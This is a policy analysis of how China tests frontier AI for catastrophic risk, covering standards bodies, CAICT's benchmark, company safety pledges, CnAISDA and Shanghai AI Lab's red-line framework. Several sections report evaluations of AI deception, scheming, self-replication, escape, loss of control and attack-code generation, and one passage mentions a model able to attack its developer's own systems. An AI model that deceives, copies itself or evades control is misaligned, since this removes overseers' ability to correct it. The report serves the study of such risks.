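Agencies and standards bodies took up little about catastrophic risk. China's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, kept the drafts' focus on current harms over frontier risks, meaning those posed by the most capable models, as AI Safety in China reported. One of them, the standard behind CAC's filing system, lists 31 risks, most of them related to content.

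In September 2025 TC260 added a guideline on responding to AI emergencies, which sorts incidents into four levels of severity. It mentions cyberattacks briefly, counting an AI that shares hacking techniques as a content security incident, but does not cover loss of control or other kinds of dangerous misuse. A company that followed the guideline would have a response team, regular drills and an up-to-date library of tests. These would be useful in a catastrophe, but the guideline does not ask companies to look for catastrophic risks.

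On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced WG9, a working group dedicated to AI safety. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had done most of the committee's work on AI safety standards while also covering subjects such as quantum computing. According to AI Safety in China, the chair of WG9 is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and the vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and an official from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team. This narrows the gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society analysts described, because the head of a laboratory that tests models for severe risks now leads the group that drafts the standards.

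At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The second idea matches point 12 of the Action Plan, published eight months earlier, and is the best sign that the plan reached the standards writers. However, Zhou had reason to suggest it even without the plan, since foreign recognition would make Shanghai AI Lab's own evaluations more valuable.

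TC260 published its priorities for 2026 four days later:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- services in which AI acts like a person
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

A standard on agents or guardrails could include a test for catastrophic risk, but none of the six is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

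TC260 has begun to study AI agents in detail. Its 90-page research report identifies 11 threats, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most are practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the committee also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report imposes no requirements.

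Agencies responded faster to OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading rapidly in China, than they had to the Initiative. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about OpenClaw on 5 February 2026, and CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security issued their own advice in March. By April TC260 had drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it safely, and the AIIA was running security tests with a focus on cloud providers. The Initiative took almost 11 months to lead to a general framework, though a guide to one product is easier to write. Still, the agencies clearly did not need a diplomatic text to start testing.

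### CAICT's benchmark and its test rounds

CAICT's benchmark went further than TC260's documents because CAICT used it to test models. CAICT launched the benchmark in April 2024, six months after the Initiative, and worked with the AIIA to get companies to take part. Accounts of the benchmark in AI Safety in China and in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, do not mention the Initiative or the Action Plan as a reason for it.

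The first version covered some unusual subjects, including a model's "appeal for power" and its "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT also tested how well models resisted adversarial attacks, such as instructions hidden in the input. But the results it published in May 2025 covered only hallucinations.

The next round was more relevant to catastrophic risk. In July 2025 CAICT released ratings for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium and two high. The full results followed in November, and AI Safety in China summarised the tests of misuse:

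| What CAICT tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Could non-experts get working attack code from a written request? | Yes, in 32.7% of attempts |
| Could the code do real harm without any changes? | Yes, for 9.5% of outputs |
| Did models refuse advanced attacks through prompts? | Less than 40% of the time |
| Did models resist requests to rewrite code maliciously? | 53.7% of the time |

CAICT deserves credit for publishing these bad results. It also warned that such models could make large-scale, autonomous cyberattacks possible. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most results in CAICT's report were anonymous. Customers could learn that Chinese coding models often produce attack code without learning which models to avoid, so no single company came under much pressure to improve.

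CAICT could download open-source models without their developers' help, so its tests in this round are not evidence that Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek ran any tests themselves.

CAICT took other catastrophic risks less seriously in 2025. The report that contained the coding results ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" because CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's head had warned about them at that summer's World AI Conference.

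Three days after CAICT's report, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with civilian and weapons uses) "increasingly prominent". China was further along in diplomacy on these risks than in testing for them. It had recently co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the international chemical weapons watchdog, which may be why the white paper singles out chemicals.

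CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026, formally adding a section on "frontier safety" that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance.

Foreign research is at least as likely a source for this change as the Action Plan. In its November report, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones mostly check that models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Three months later, it added frontier risks to its own evaluations. Ding also found close attention to foreign work in another CAICT report, which cited German research on ways to get around a model's safeguards.

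In March 2026 CAICT announced its next round, which would work as follows:

1. Companies register their models.
2. CAICT evaluates them in June and July.
3. CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results.

Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. The certificate gives companies a reason to take part, especially those with cautious business customers, but they can earn it only on the tests CAICT chooses to run. The tests Ding picked out from the announcement covered coding models, smartphones, development platforms and automated security tools. According to AI Safety in China, the categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

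Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, so testing only for harmful content would have greatly overstated their safety.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law is binding, unlike the frameworks and the benchmark. On 28 October 2025, three months after the Action Plan, China revised the law for the first time since 2017 and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight.

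The word "evaluation" in Article 20 gives agencies a legal basis to cite for building a testing system. But the article is in the chapter on support and promotion, which is about what the state does, and a company does not breach it by never testing a model for catastrophic risk. AI Safety in China concluded that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address specific risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

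### The missing rule

Although China has called for testing in its diplomacy, as of late 2026 no Chinese rule appears to require developers to test a model for catastrophic risk before they release it.

China has the means to impose such a test. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. But regulators first built this system to protect the state's control of information online, and its tests still reflect that purpose. CAC could presumably add questions about pathogens or malware to the filing process. A test of whether an agent can copy itself to another machine would be harder to add, since it does not fit into a question bank.

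Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one of two scholarly proposals for a Chinese AI law, confirmed in an interview that the rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to ChinAI's summary of the interview, the rules rely mainly on researchers' "ethical conduct" and on timely reports to the government.

Open-weight models are another gap. Zhang and other Chinese experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in *Science* in 2025 that China regulates those who provide AI services to users but exempts research and the open-sourcing of models. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights without the checks required for a public chatbot. The experts wanted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and more evidence from developers that their safety measures work. In a later paper,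 Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, argued that China had no adequate way to assess the risks of open-source models and proposed a permanent centre to do so.

Others want a general law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the other proposal, has argued that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend dangerous AI development. In early 2026, the academy published an outline for the next version of its proposal, which would require developers to monitor and assess risks that could lead to catastrophe. These are suggestions from scholars, and Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs such a law.

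The government may be moving in the same direction. In November 2026, officials said they were preparing safety standards covering AI systems from development through deployment, as well as legislation on important AI applications. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises several news reports, describes the standards as among the most comprehensive efforts to address the possibility of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable, and it is unclear whether the standards will include a mandatory test.

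## The safety pledges Chinese companies signed

No Chinese rule makes developers test for catastrophic risk before a release, so their voluntary promises matter more. Chinese companies have signed two sets of these. Three joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The same three and 19 others signed the commitments that the AIIA launched in December 2024. The AIIA text seems to take most of its practical content from Seoul and most of its introduction from the Initiative, but it leaves out the part of the Seoul commitments that could stop a release.

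### What the Seoul commitments require

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company promises to:

1. assess the risks of its most capable models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", explain how it chose them and give specific examples
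3. explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
4. decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if nothing brings the risk down far enough
5. publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025

Suppose a company decides that its model must never be able to guide an untrained person through growing a pathogen. It needs a test for that ability, a threshold for results that are too dangerous, and safeguards to apply if the model reaches that threshold. If the safeguards don't work, the company has promised to withhold the model. A company that kept this promise would run tests (level three of the five levels of practice) and change a release when a result was bad enough (level five).

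Under the commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody enforces them. A company can also withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much about its business. Home governments are supposed to help define the thresholds "as appropriate", but the Chinese government had not defined its own "risk levels".

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories, but the UK government's announcement still drew attention to the Chinese participation. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

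On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four companies to its list: MiniMax, 01.AI (a start-up founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee) and the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety.

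### What 17 companies promised in December 2024

Far more Chinese companies signed the AIIA commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates the signing to 24 December 2024 and calls the result the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, 01.AI, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud arm) and two state-owned telecoms groups, but not Moonshot.

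The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) has six commitments:

1. Risk management: appoint a leader for AI safety, set up specialised teams, define "realistic" risk baselines, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases.
2. Model testing: have red-teaming experts test models before releasing or updating them.
3. Data: guard against poisoned training data, and encrypt and restrict access to the data that users and businesses provide.
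4. Infrastructure: monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, try to break into them regularly, and prepare for incidents.
5. Transparency: disclose safety measures and explain each model's abilities, proper uses, limitations and potential risks.
6. Frontier research: study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

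The testing commitment is the most important one, but it does not specify any danger to test for. Under it, companies testing large models should give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could reasonably claim to have kept the promise by checking whether its model gives sound legal advice, without trying the biology test that Shanghai AI Lab uses.

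The "realistic" risk baselines are the closest thing to Seoul's thresholds. But companies do not have to publish their baselines or link them to severe harm, and they have not promised to take any particular action when a model crosses one.

### Which text the pledge descends from

The AIIA commitments came seven months after the Seoul summit and fourteen months after the Initiative, so the drafters could have used both. The wording of the commitments is a better guide than their timing to what the drafters took from each.

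| AIIA commitments | Closest match in the Seoul commitments | Closest match in the Initiative | Closer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction: AI's "profound influence" and its "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" | None | Almost the same two sentences | Initiative |
| 1. Safety leader and teams | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | Clear responsibilities for those involved in AI | Seoul |
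| 1. Risk baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Undefined "risk levels" | Seoul, much weakened |
| 1. Precautions for open source | None | Open-source access, with no precautions | Neither |
| 2. Red-teaming before release | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | A testing system based on risk levels | Seoul, without the threats |
| 3. Data protection | Protection of unreleased model weights | Privacy, data security and accurate data | Initiative |
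| 4. Secure infrastructure | Cybersecurity and protection against insiders | None | Seoul, loosely |
| 5. Disclosure of abilities, uses and limitations | Public reports on the same three subjects | Technology that others can review, monitor and trace | Seoul |
| 6. Research on bias and "uncontrollable elements" | Research on risks to society | Human control; avoiding discrimination | Both |
| 6. AI that helps with society's most pressing challenges | AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges" | AI for sustainable development and global challenges | Seoul |

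The transparency commitments are particularly good evidence that the AIIA commitments drew on Seoul. The Seoul and AIIA texts ask companies to disclose the same three things, and the Initiative has no similar list. Singer also concludes that Seoul probably inspired the AIIA commitments directly, because the two texts are so similar and the language is "sometimes identical". The organisers had told Chinese companies about the Seoul commitments, which makes this more plausible.

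Only the Seoul text mentions severe threats, although Singer describes both sets of commitments as promising red-teaming to find them. The AIIA drafters probably left out these threats and the thresholds on purpose, since they kept so much of the surrounding material. Singer suggests this was because red lines might have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

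The main evidence that the Initiative influenced the pledge is the pledge's introduction, which follows the opening of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs text so closely that the drafters must have worked from it or from something copied from it. The data commitment also resembles the Initiative, but it is weaker evidence because China has had separate laws on data security and personal information since 2021, and companies would have expected any Chinese pledge to cover these subjects.

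CAICT's later requests to the signatories also suggest foreign influence. It asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and their evaluation datasets. According to Concordia AI, CAICT encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to two American policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out in advance which dangerous abilities each company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. CAICT was therefore asking for more than the AIIA text required, and its examples came from the companies most closely associated with the Seoul approach.

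CAICT's AI safety governance report of January 2026 discusses the AIIA and Seoul commitments in the same paragraph. It describes the Seoul commitments only as a promise to complete specified tests before release and doesn't mention thresholds. Elsewhere, the report cites the Initiative for its testing system, alongside an international management standard and an American risk framework. CAICT then complains that developers struggle to put such abstract principles into practice. CAICT drafted the AIIA commitments, and if it found the Initiative too abstract to guide developers, it probably got the idea of red-teaming before release from another source.

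The AIIA began writing pledges before the Initiative. Its working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced a joint pledge on industry self-discipline in 2019 and 2020. Singer credits that work with laying the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On this evidence, the Shanghai Declaration's clause on self-discipline encouraged a practice the AIIA had already begun.

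The Initiative may still have helped indirectly. Singer argues that a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots, and that China often launches a domestic project in the party's own language before it joins an international effort. The Initiative came two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a British summit. An introduction modelled on the Initiative could have made a largely foreign set of practices easier for officials and state-owned companies to accept. It's unclear how many signatories needed this reassurance, but Zhipu, at least, had signed the original Seoul text without it.

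### The July 2025 revision

CAICT led the release of a revised text at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, the same day as the Action Plan. CnAISDA hosted the session, and its members launched the text. The revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), has the same first five commitments as the AIIA original, apart from small changes in wording, but a different sixth and a new seventh.

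The sixth commitment now covers misuse, calling for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and for preventing abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI points out that the commitment does not define these risks. The drafters may well have had weapons in mind, since CAICT's head warned about them at the same session, but a company that reads only the text could take "high-risk scenarios" to mean fraud.

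The 2025 revision also dropped the 2024 version's call for companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest the earlier version came to addressing loss of control. The new version mentions neither those technologies nor the problem of control. The commitment therefore became broader on misuse but narrower on loss of control, an odd change in a year when AI agents were spreading quickly.

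In the seventh commitment, companies promise to join global discussions of AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to help close gaps in access to AI between countries and between people. China's diplomacy affected this commitment more clearly than the others, since the Initiative and the Action Plan have the same themes. The commitment has little to do with testing, and a company could keep its promise to join discussions and share experience by sending someone to a conference to describe its methods in general terms.

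The drafters evidently considered how the text would look abroad. In the Chinese version, companies recognise that self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society (社会信任). The English version changes this to "the trust of the international community". CAICT's announcement of the framework also reported that foreign participants at the conference had praised China's work on voluntary commitments. An interest in foreign approval does not make the pledge empty, because a developer that sells abroad may have more reason to keep a promise that foreigners know about.

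Five more companies had signed the AIIA commitments by then, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so the pledge covered little more of the risk than before.

CAICT and the AIIA also opened a website with 43 examples of how 18 companies were carrying out the original six commitments. The examples covered topics including safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, without detail on what individual companies did. CAICT had asked companies for information about evaluation datasets and risk methods in March, and either they did not provide much or CAICT chose not to publish what they sent.

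### Whether DeepSeek dropped out

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", which suggests that DeepSeek had backed away from its earlier promise. The opposing view is that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the first round's commitments.

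CAICT's documents resolve most of the doubt about DeepSeek, and there is no sign that it withdrew from the AIIA commitments. The published text of the July 2025 framework lists no company signatories, so Alibaba, Zhipu and every other company are missing as well as DeepSeek. The framework was launched by the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. CAICT's January 2026 report treats the framework as a separate release and puts the number of companies that had signed the AIIA commitments at 22, which matches the original 17, including DeepSeek, plus the five newcomers.

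The framework was more than a work plan, because it consists of seven commitments written as promises. CAICT did describe disclosure and testing as the next steps, but those were ways to implement the commitments. Eighteen of the 22 signatories disclosed their practices, but the report does not name them, so DeepSeek could be one of the four that disclosed nothing.

### How far companies have kept their promises

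The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one with a deadline, the publication of a safety framework by February 2025. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies on frontier safety in March. All twelve were Seoul signatories and none was Chinese:

| Seoul signatories | Number | With a published policy in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
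| Chinese | 3 | 0 |
| From other countries | 17 | 12 |

The other five companies without a policy were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia and Magic had published policies even though they, like MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed only days before the deadline.

Later in 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments, and they called compliance worldwide "patchy". By November, the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu's framework as published and its implementation as under way, the same status as OpenAI's. Anthropic and xAI were further along and had "substantially implemented" their frameworks, according to their own survey answers. Google DeepMind and Meta had also published frameworks, but it was unclear how far they had implemented them. By this measure, Zhipu was no longer behind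 the Western signatories as a group, although it had published late.

There is no comparable evidence of a framework from MiniMax or 01.AI. In 2026 MiniMax discovered that its M4 model could attack the company's own systems, which suggests that it was doing some of the testing the Seoul commitments call for. It was still obliged to tell the public which results would make it withhold a model.

The AIIA commitments are harder to judge because they contain little that an outsider could check. Most signatories disclosed at least something about their safety practices, which counts as partial compliance with the transparency commitment. Outsiders cannot tell how widely companies keep the promise to test before release. The low publication rate that SemiAnalysis found does not show a breach, because the AIIA text covers disclosure of safety measures, abilities, limitations and potential risks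 but contains no explicit promise to publish results for each model.

CAICT suggested in January 2026 that testing and cooperation with third parties could in future ensure that companies' disclosures were true, which implies that no one was checking them systematically. A Western company that publishes thresholds may not keep to them, but outsiders can compare its behaviour with what it published. They can't do this for a Chinese company if they have never seen its "realistic" baseline.

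The examples in CAICT's report also suggest that few Chinese companies had disclosed plans for catastrophic risks. CAICT cited China Mobile's internal guidelines and Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as examples of everyday risk management. But it cited OpenAI for deciding in advance how much frontier risk to accept, and Anthropic, Apollo Research and other foreign groups for tests that look for deception or hidden abilities. CAICT had 43 Chinese practices to choose from and a strong incentive to promote them, so it would probably have cited any signatory that had described a threshold or test of this kind.

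Unlike the other leading developers, Moonshot was on neither list of signatories in the latest counts CAICT gave in that report, six months before the release of Kimi K3.

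## Bodies and events that present Chinese AI safety work abroad

CAICT revised the companies' pledge partly for a foreign audience. Foreigners are a main audience for CnAISDA and the World AI Conference, so if the wish to look responsible abroad leads to catastrophic-risk testing anywhere in China, it should be easiest to see at those two. But CnAISDA, which exists because of diplomacy, is not known to have run any tests. Shanghai AI Lab has run many, and it has reasons to do so that have little to do with diplomacy.

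### CnAISDA and its members

CnAISDA first appeared in February 2025 in Paris, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit. Its backers described it in English as China's version of an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States already had such institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons.

The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) gives a different impression. It means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", so development comes before safety, and AI Frontiers notes that the last word means "network", not "association". "Network" is more accurate. Tsinghua University lists eight founding institutions:

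- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- Shanghai AI Lab
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

In 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers, and its address and phone number were Tsinghua's. The lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that it was not trying to change how Chinese companies test their models.

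It has well-connected people. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. CCID, a research centre under the industry ministry, is an unusual member because it has little background in AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that CCID may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

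For five months it was unclear whether the government backed CnAISDA. Then Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the NDRC, told the 2025 conference that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement fits what Sheehan had heard about the NDRC overseeing CnAISDA.

### Why the government backed CnAISDA

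Singer and colleagues conclude, from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, that this backing probably comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. This is a judgement about motives, and nobody has published the decision. But CnAISDA's design fits their conclusion well, because it gives China a voice in talks among safety institutes, which take place outside the United Nations, without placing new obligations on Chinese developers.

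In 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system" at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term policy. According to AI Frontiers, many outsiders took this as a hint that China would create an institute to test advanced models at home. CnAISDA is less domestically focused than they expected and has no supervisory role.

The Initiative does not seem to have prompted CnAISDA either. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. The British summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 raised the subject's standing in China, and the first foreign safety institutes followed. A group of experts with ties to both the government and foreign researchers then worked out what a Chinese counterpart could look like. China would have had little reason to build one without the British and American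 institutes, but it is much harder to argue that CnAISDA would not exist without the Initiative.

Like the Initiative, CnAISDA's founding document raises concerns about terrorists misusing AI. It also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, which neither the Initiative nor the Declaration mentions. On paper, CnAISDA went further than China's official diplomacy had by that point.

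### Whether CnAISDA has tested anything

Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that CnAISDA was not testing models and did not appear to be set up to do so, and that its international work had not yet led to rigorous evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

A year later there was still no public sign that CnAISDA had run or commissioned a test. Its closed-door meeting on evaluation at the 2026 conference drew more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and South Korea and science officials from foreign embassies. In Tsinghua University's account of the meeting, all the technical work came from member institutions. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are. CnAISDA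 promised to "continue to advance research" on evaluation, but the account doesn't mention any model it planned to test. The topics for discussion included what role AI safety institutions should have, so the participants evidently considered that question open.

In Graylin and colleagues' report on the 2026 conference, Paul Triolo argues that China's AI safety work is divided between Shanghai and Beijing, and that outsiders were wrong to look for a single safety institute. In his account, Shanghai AI Lab builds the technical infrastructure for evaluation, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to evaluate and why. One of the Beijing groups belongs to Zeng Yi, who is also one of CnAISDA's leaders. Triolo credits that group with *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests that includes a section on catastrophic and existential risks. One test in that section measures whether a model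 can and would make unauthorised copies of itself, and another measures how well it can help someone design or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A third covers people depending on AI so heavily that they lose the ability to think and decide for themselves.

Triolo is right that a country can test models well without a central institute, but the division of labour weakens the case that CnAISDA drives testing. Several of its members were evaluating models before it existed. CAICT, for example, launched its benchmark ten months before the Paris summit. CnAISDA may have given these institutions more influence and a bigger foreign audience, which could help them raise money for later tests.

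### The World AI Conference as a stage

Shanghai created the World AI Conference for domestic reasons. It began in 2018, a year after China's first national AI strategy, and a city action plan for 2019 to 2021 described it as a platform for gathering "global innovation resources", as Thome recounts. The early editions drew attention with celebrity speakers such as Elon Musk and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who debated the future of AI in 2019.

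The conference took on a diplomatic role later. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2024 and 2025, and Concordia AI notes that no official of his rank had attended before. Xi attended in 2026, and a UN secretary-general also spoke there. The Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) argues that domestic motives explain Xi's attendance as much as geopolitics does.

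The same episode calls the conference "Shanghai's baby" and contrasts it with the World Internet Conference, which CAC runs. CAC, unlike the city of Shanghai, can require testing nationwide, and it would have a more direct reason to have test results ready each July if the conference were its own.

Safety also became more prominent in the programme. In 2024 the three main forums covered global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers. In 2025 CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first main session with an explicit focus on AI safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it, and the speakers included Yao, Xue, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the head of CAICT.

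The number of smaller events hardly changed. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when there were more than 100 forums in total. The count includes governance forums where catastrophic risk may not have come up, and Concordia AI hosts one of the forums. Still, it suggests that the organisers gave safety a more prominent place in 2025 but not much more of the programme.

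AI safety testing was already one of the four topics at Concordia AI's forum on 5 July 2024, the day after the Declaration came out. The organisers must therefore have chosen the topic before they could respond to the published text.

Singer and colleagues had proposed the 2025 conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were modest. Li's main messages closely resembled those of the year before, and the revised company commitments that CnAISDA's members launched were vague about severe risks.

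Some scientists used stronger language around the conference. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned in a keynote that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. Just before the conference, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Shanghai and signed a statement calling for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. They also wanted frontier developers to provide assurance that their systems were safe. The signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab. Zhu's signature is some evidence of concern inside StepFun, but it does not commit the company to run any tests.

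The 2026 Chair's Statement dropped the testing clause that the Declaration and the Action Plan had contained, even though Xi attended that year. This suggests that political rank does not drive testing. Xi's presence probably made it safer for Chinese officials and companies to talk about loss of control, but it came with no new instruction to measure it.

The foreign audience has changed as well. Hinton and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt came in 2025, but Thome reports that neither was there in 2026, when the conference aimed its message especially at developing countries. It was still a large public event, with more than 1,100 exhibiting companies and over 400,000 visits, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*. A company will probably impress these visitors more with a cheap, capable model than with a report on how it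 handles pathogens.

### Red lines and early-warning indicators

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most substantial safety work released at any of these conferences. The framework is a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers the whole process of managing severe risks, from identifying them and setting thresholds to testing, safeguards and internal governance.

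The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator that a model should reach first. In biology, for example, a yellow line might be the ability to find mistakes in a laboratory protocol, while a red line might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a working weapon. The gap between the two is supposed to give developers time to add safeguards. The laboratory uses these lines to sort its results into green, yellow and red zones.

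The framework bases its assessment of danger on a model's abilities, the environment in which people deploy it, and the source of the threat. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities is more worrying as an agent with internet access than as a chatbot inside one company, and more worrying still if a criminal group is using it.

The framework thus supplies the definitions that the Initiative's "risk levels" lacked, although no developer has to use them.

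### The study of 18 models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* put the thresholds to use on 18 models in seven risk areas. None crossed a red line, but the results varied by area:

| Risk area | What could go wrong | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A model carries out or assists attacks on computer systems | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | A model helps someone make a weapon | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
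| Persuasion and manipulation | A model changes people's views in harmful ways | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | A model hides what it is doing or why | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | A model improves AI systems without human oversight | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | A model copies itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
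| Collusion | Several AI systems work together to cause harm | No model crossed a red line |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse on deception and self-replication, the areas most closely related to loss of control.

The study was an advance for China. Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on deception or weapons, according to AI Frontiers. AI Frontiers also reports that the laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the study as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were converging on the same risks and methods. The laboratory therefore got its methods at least partly from foreign software and research that anyone could use, without needing a diplomatic agreement.

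The July 2025 results are now old. The cyber offence result should not reassure anyone about current models, given what MiniMax later found in its M4 model.

The laboratory's February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* kept the seven areas and added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, its benchmark for hacking in realistic computer environments. New escape scenarios for self-replication test whether agents spread to more computing resources or act to keep themselves running. The researchers also tried to reduce deception by lowering the share of examples of bad behaviour in the data, and models became slightly but measurably more honest.

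### What the timing proves

The Action Plan cannot have caused the 2025 study, although the two came out at the same time. Testing 18 models in seven areas takes a good deal of preparation, and the laboratory had finished by the time the plan was public. Someone at the laboratory may have known in advance what the plan would contain, but there is no public evidence of that.

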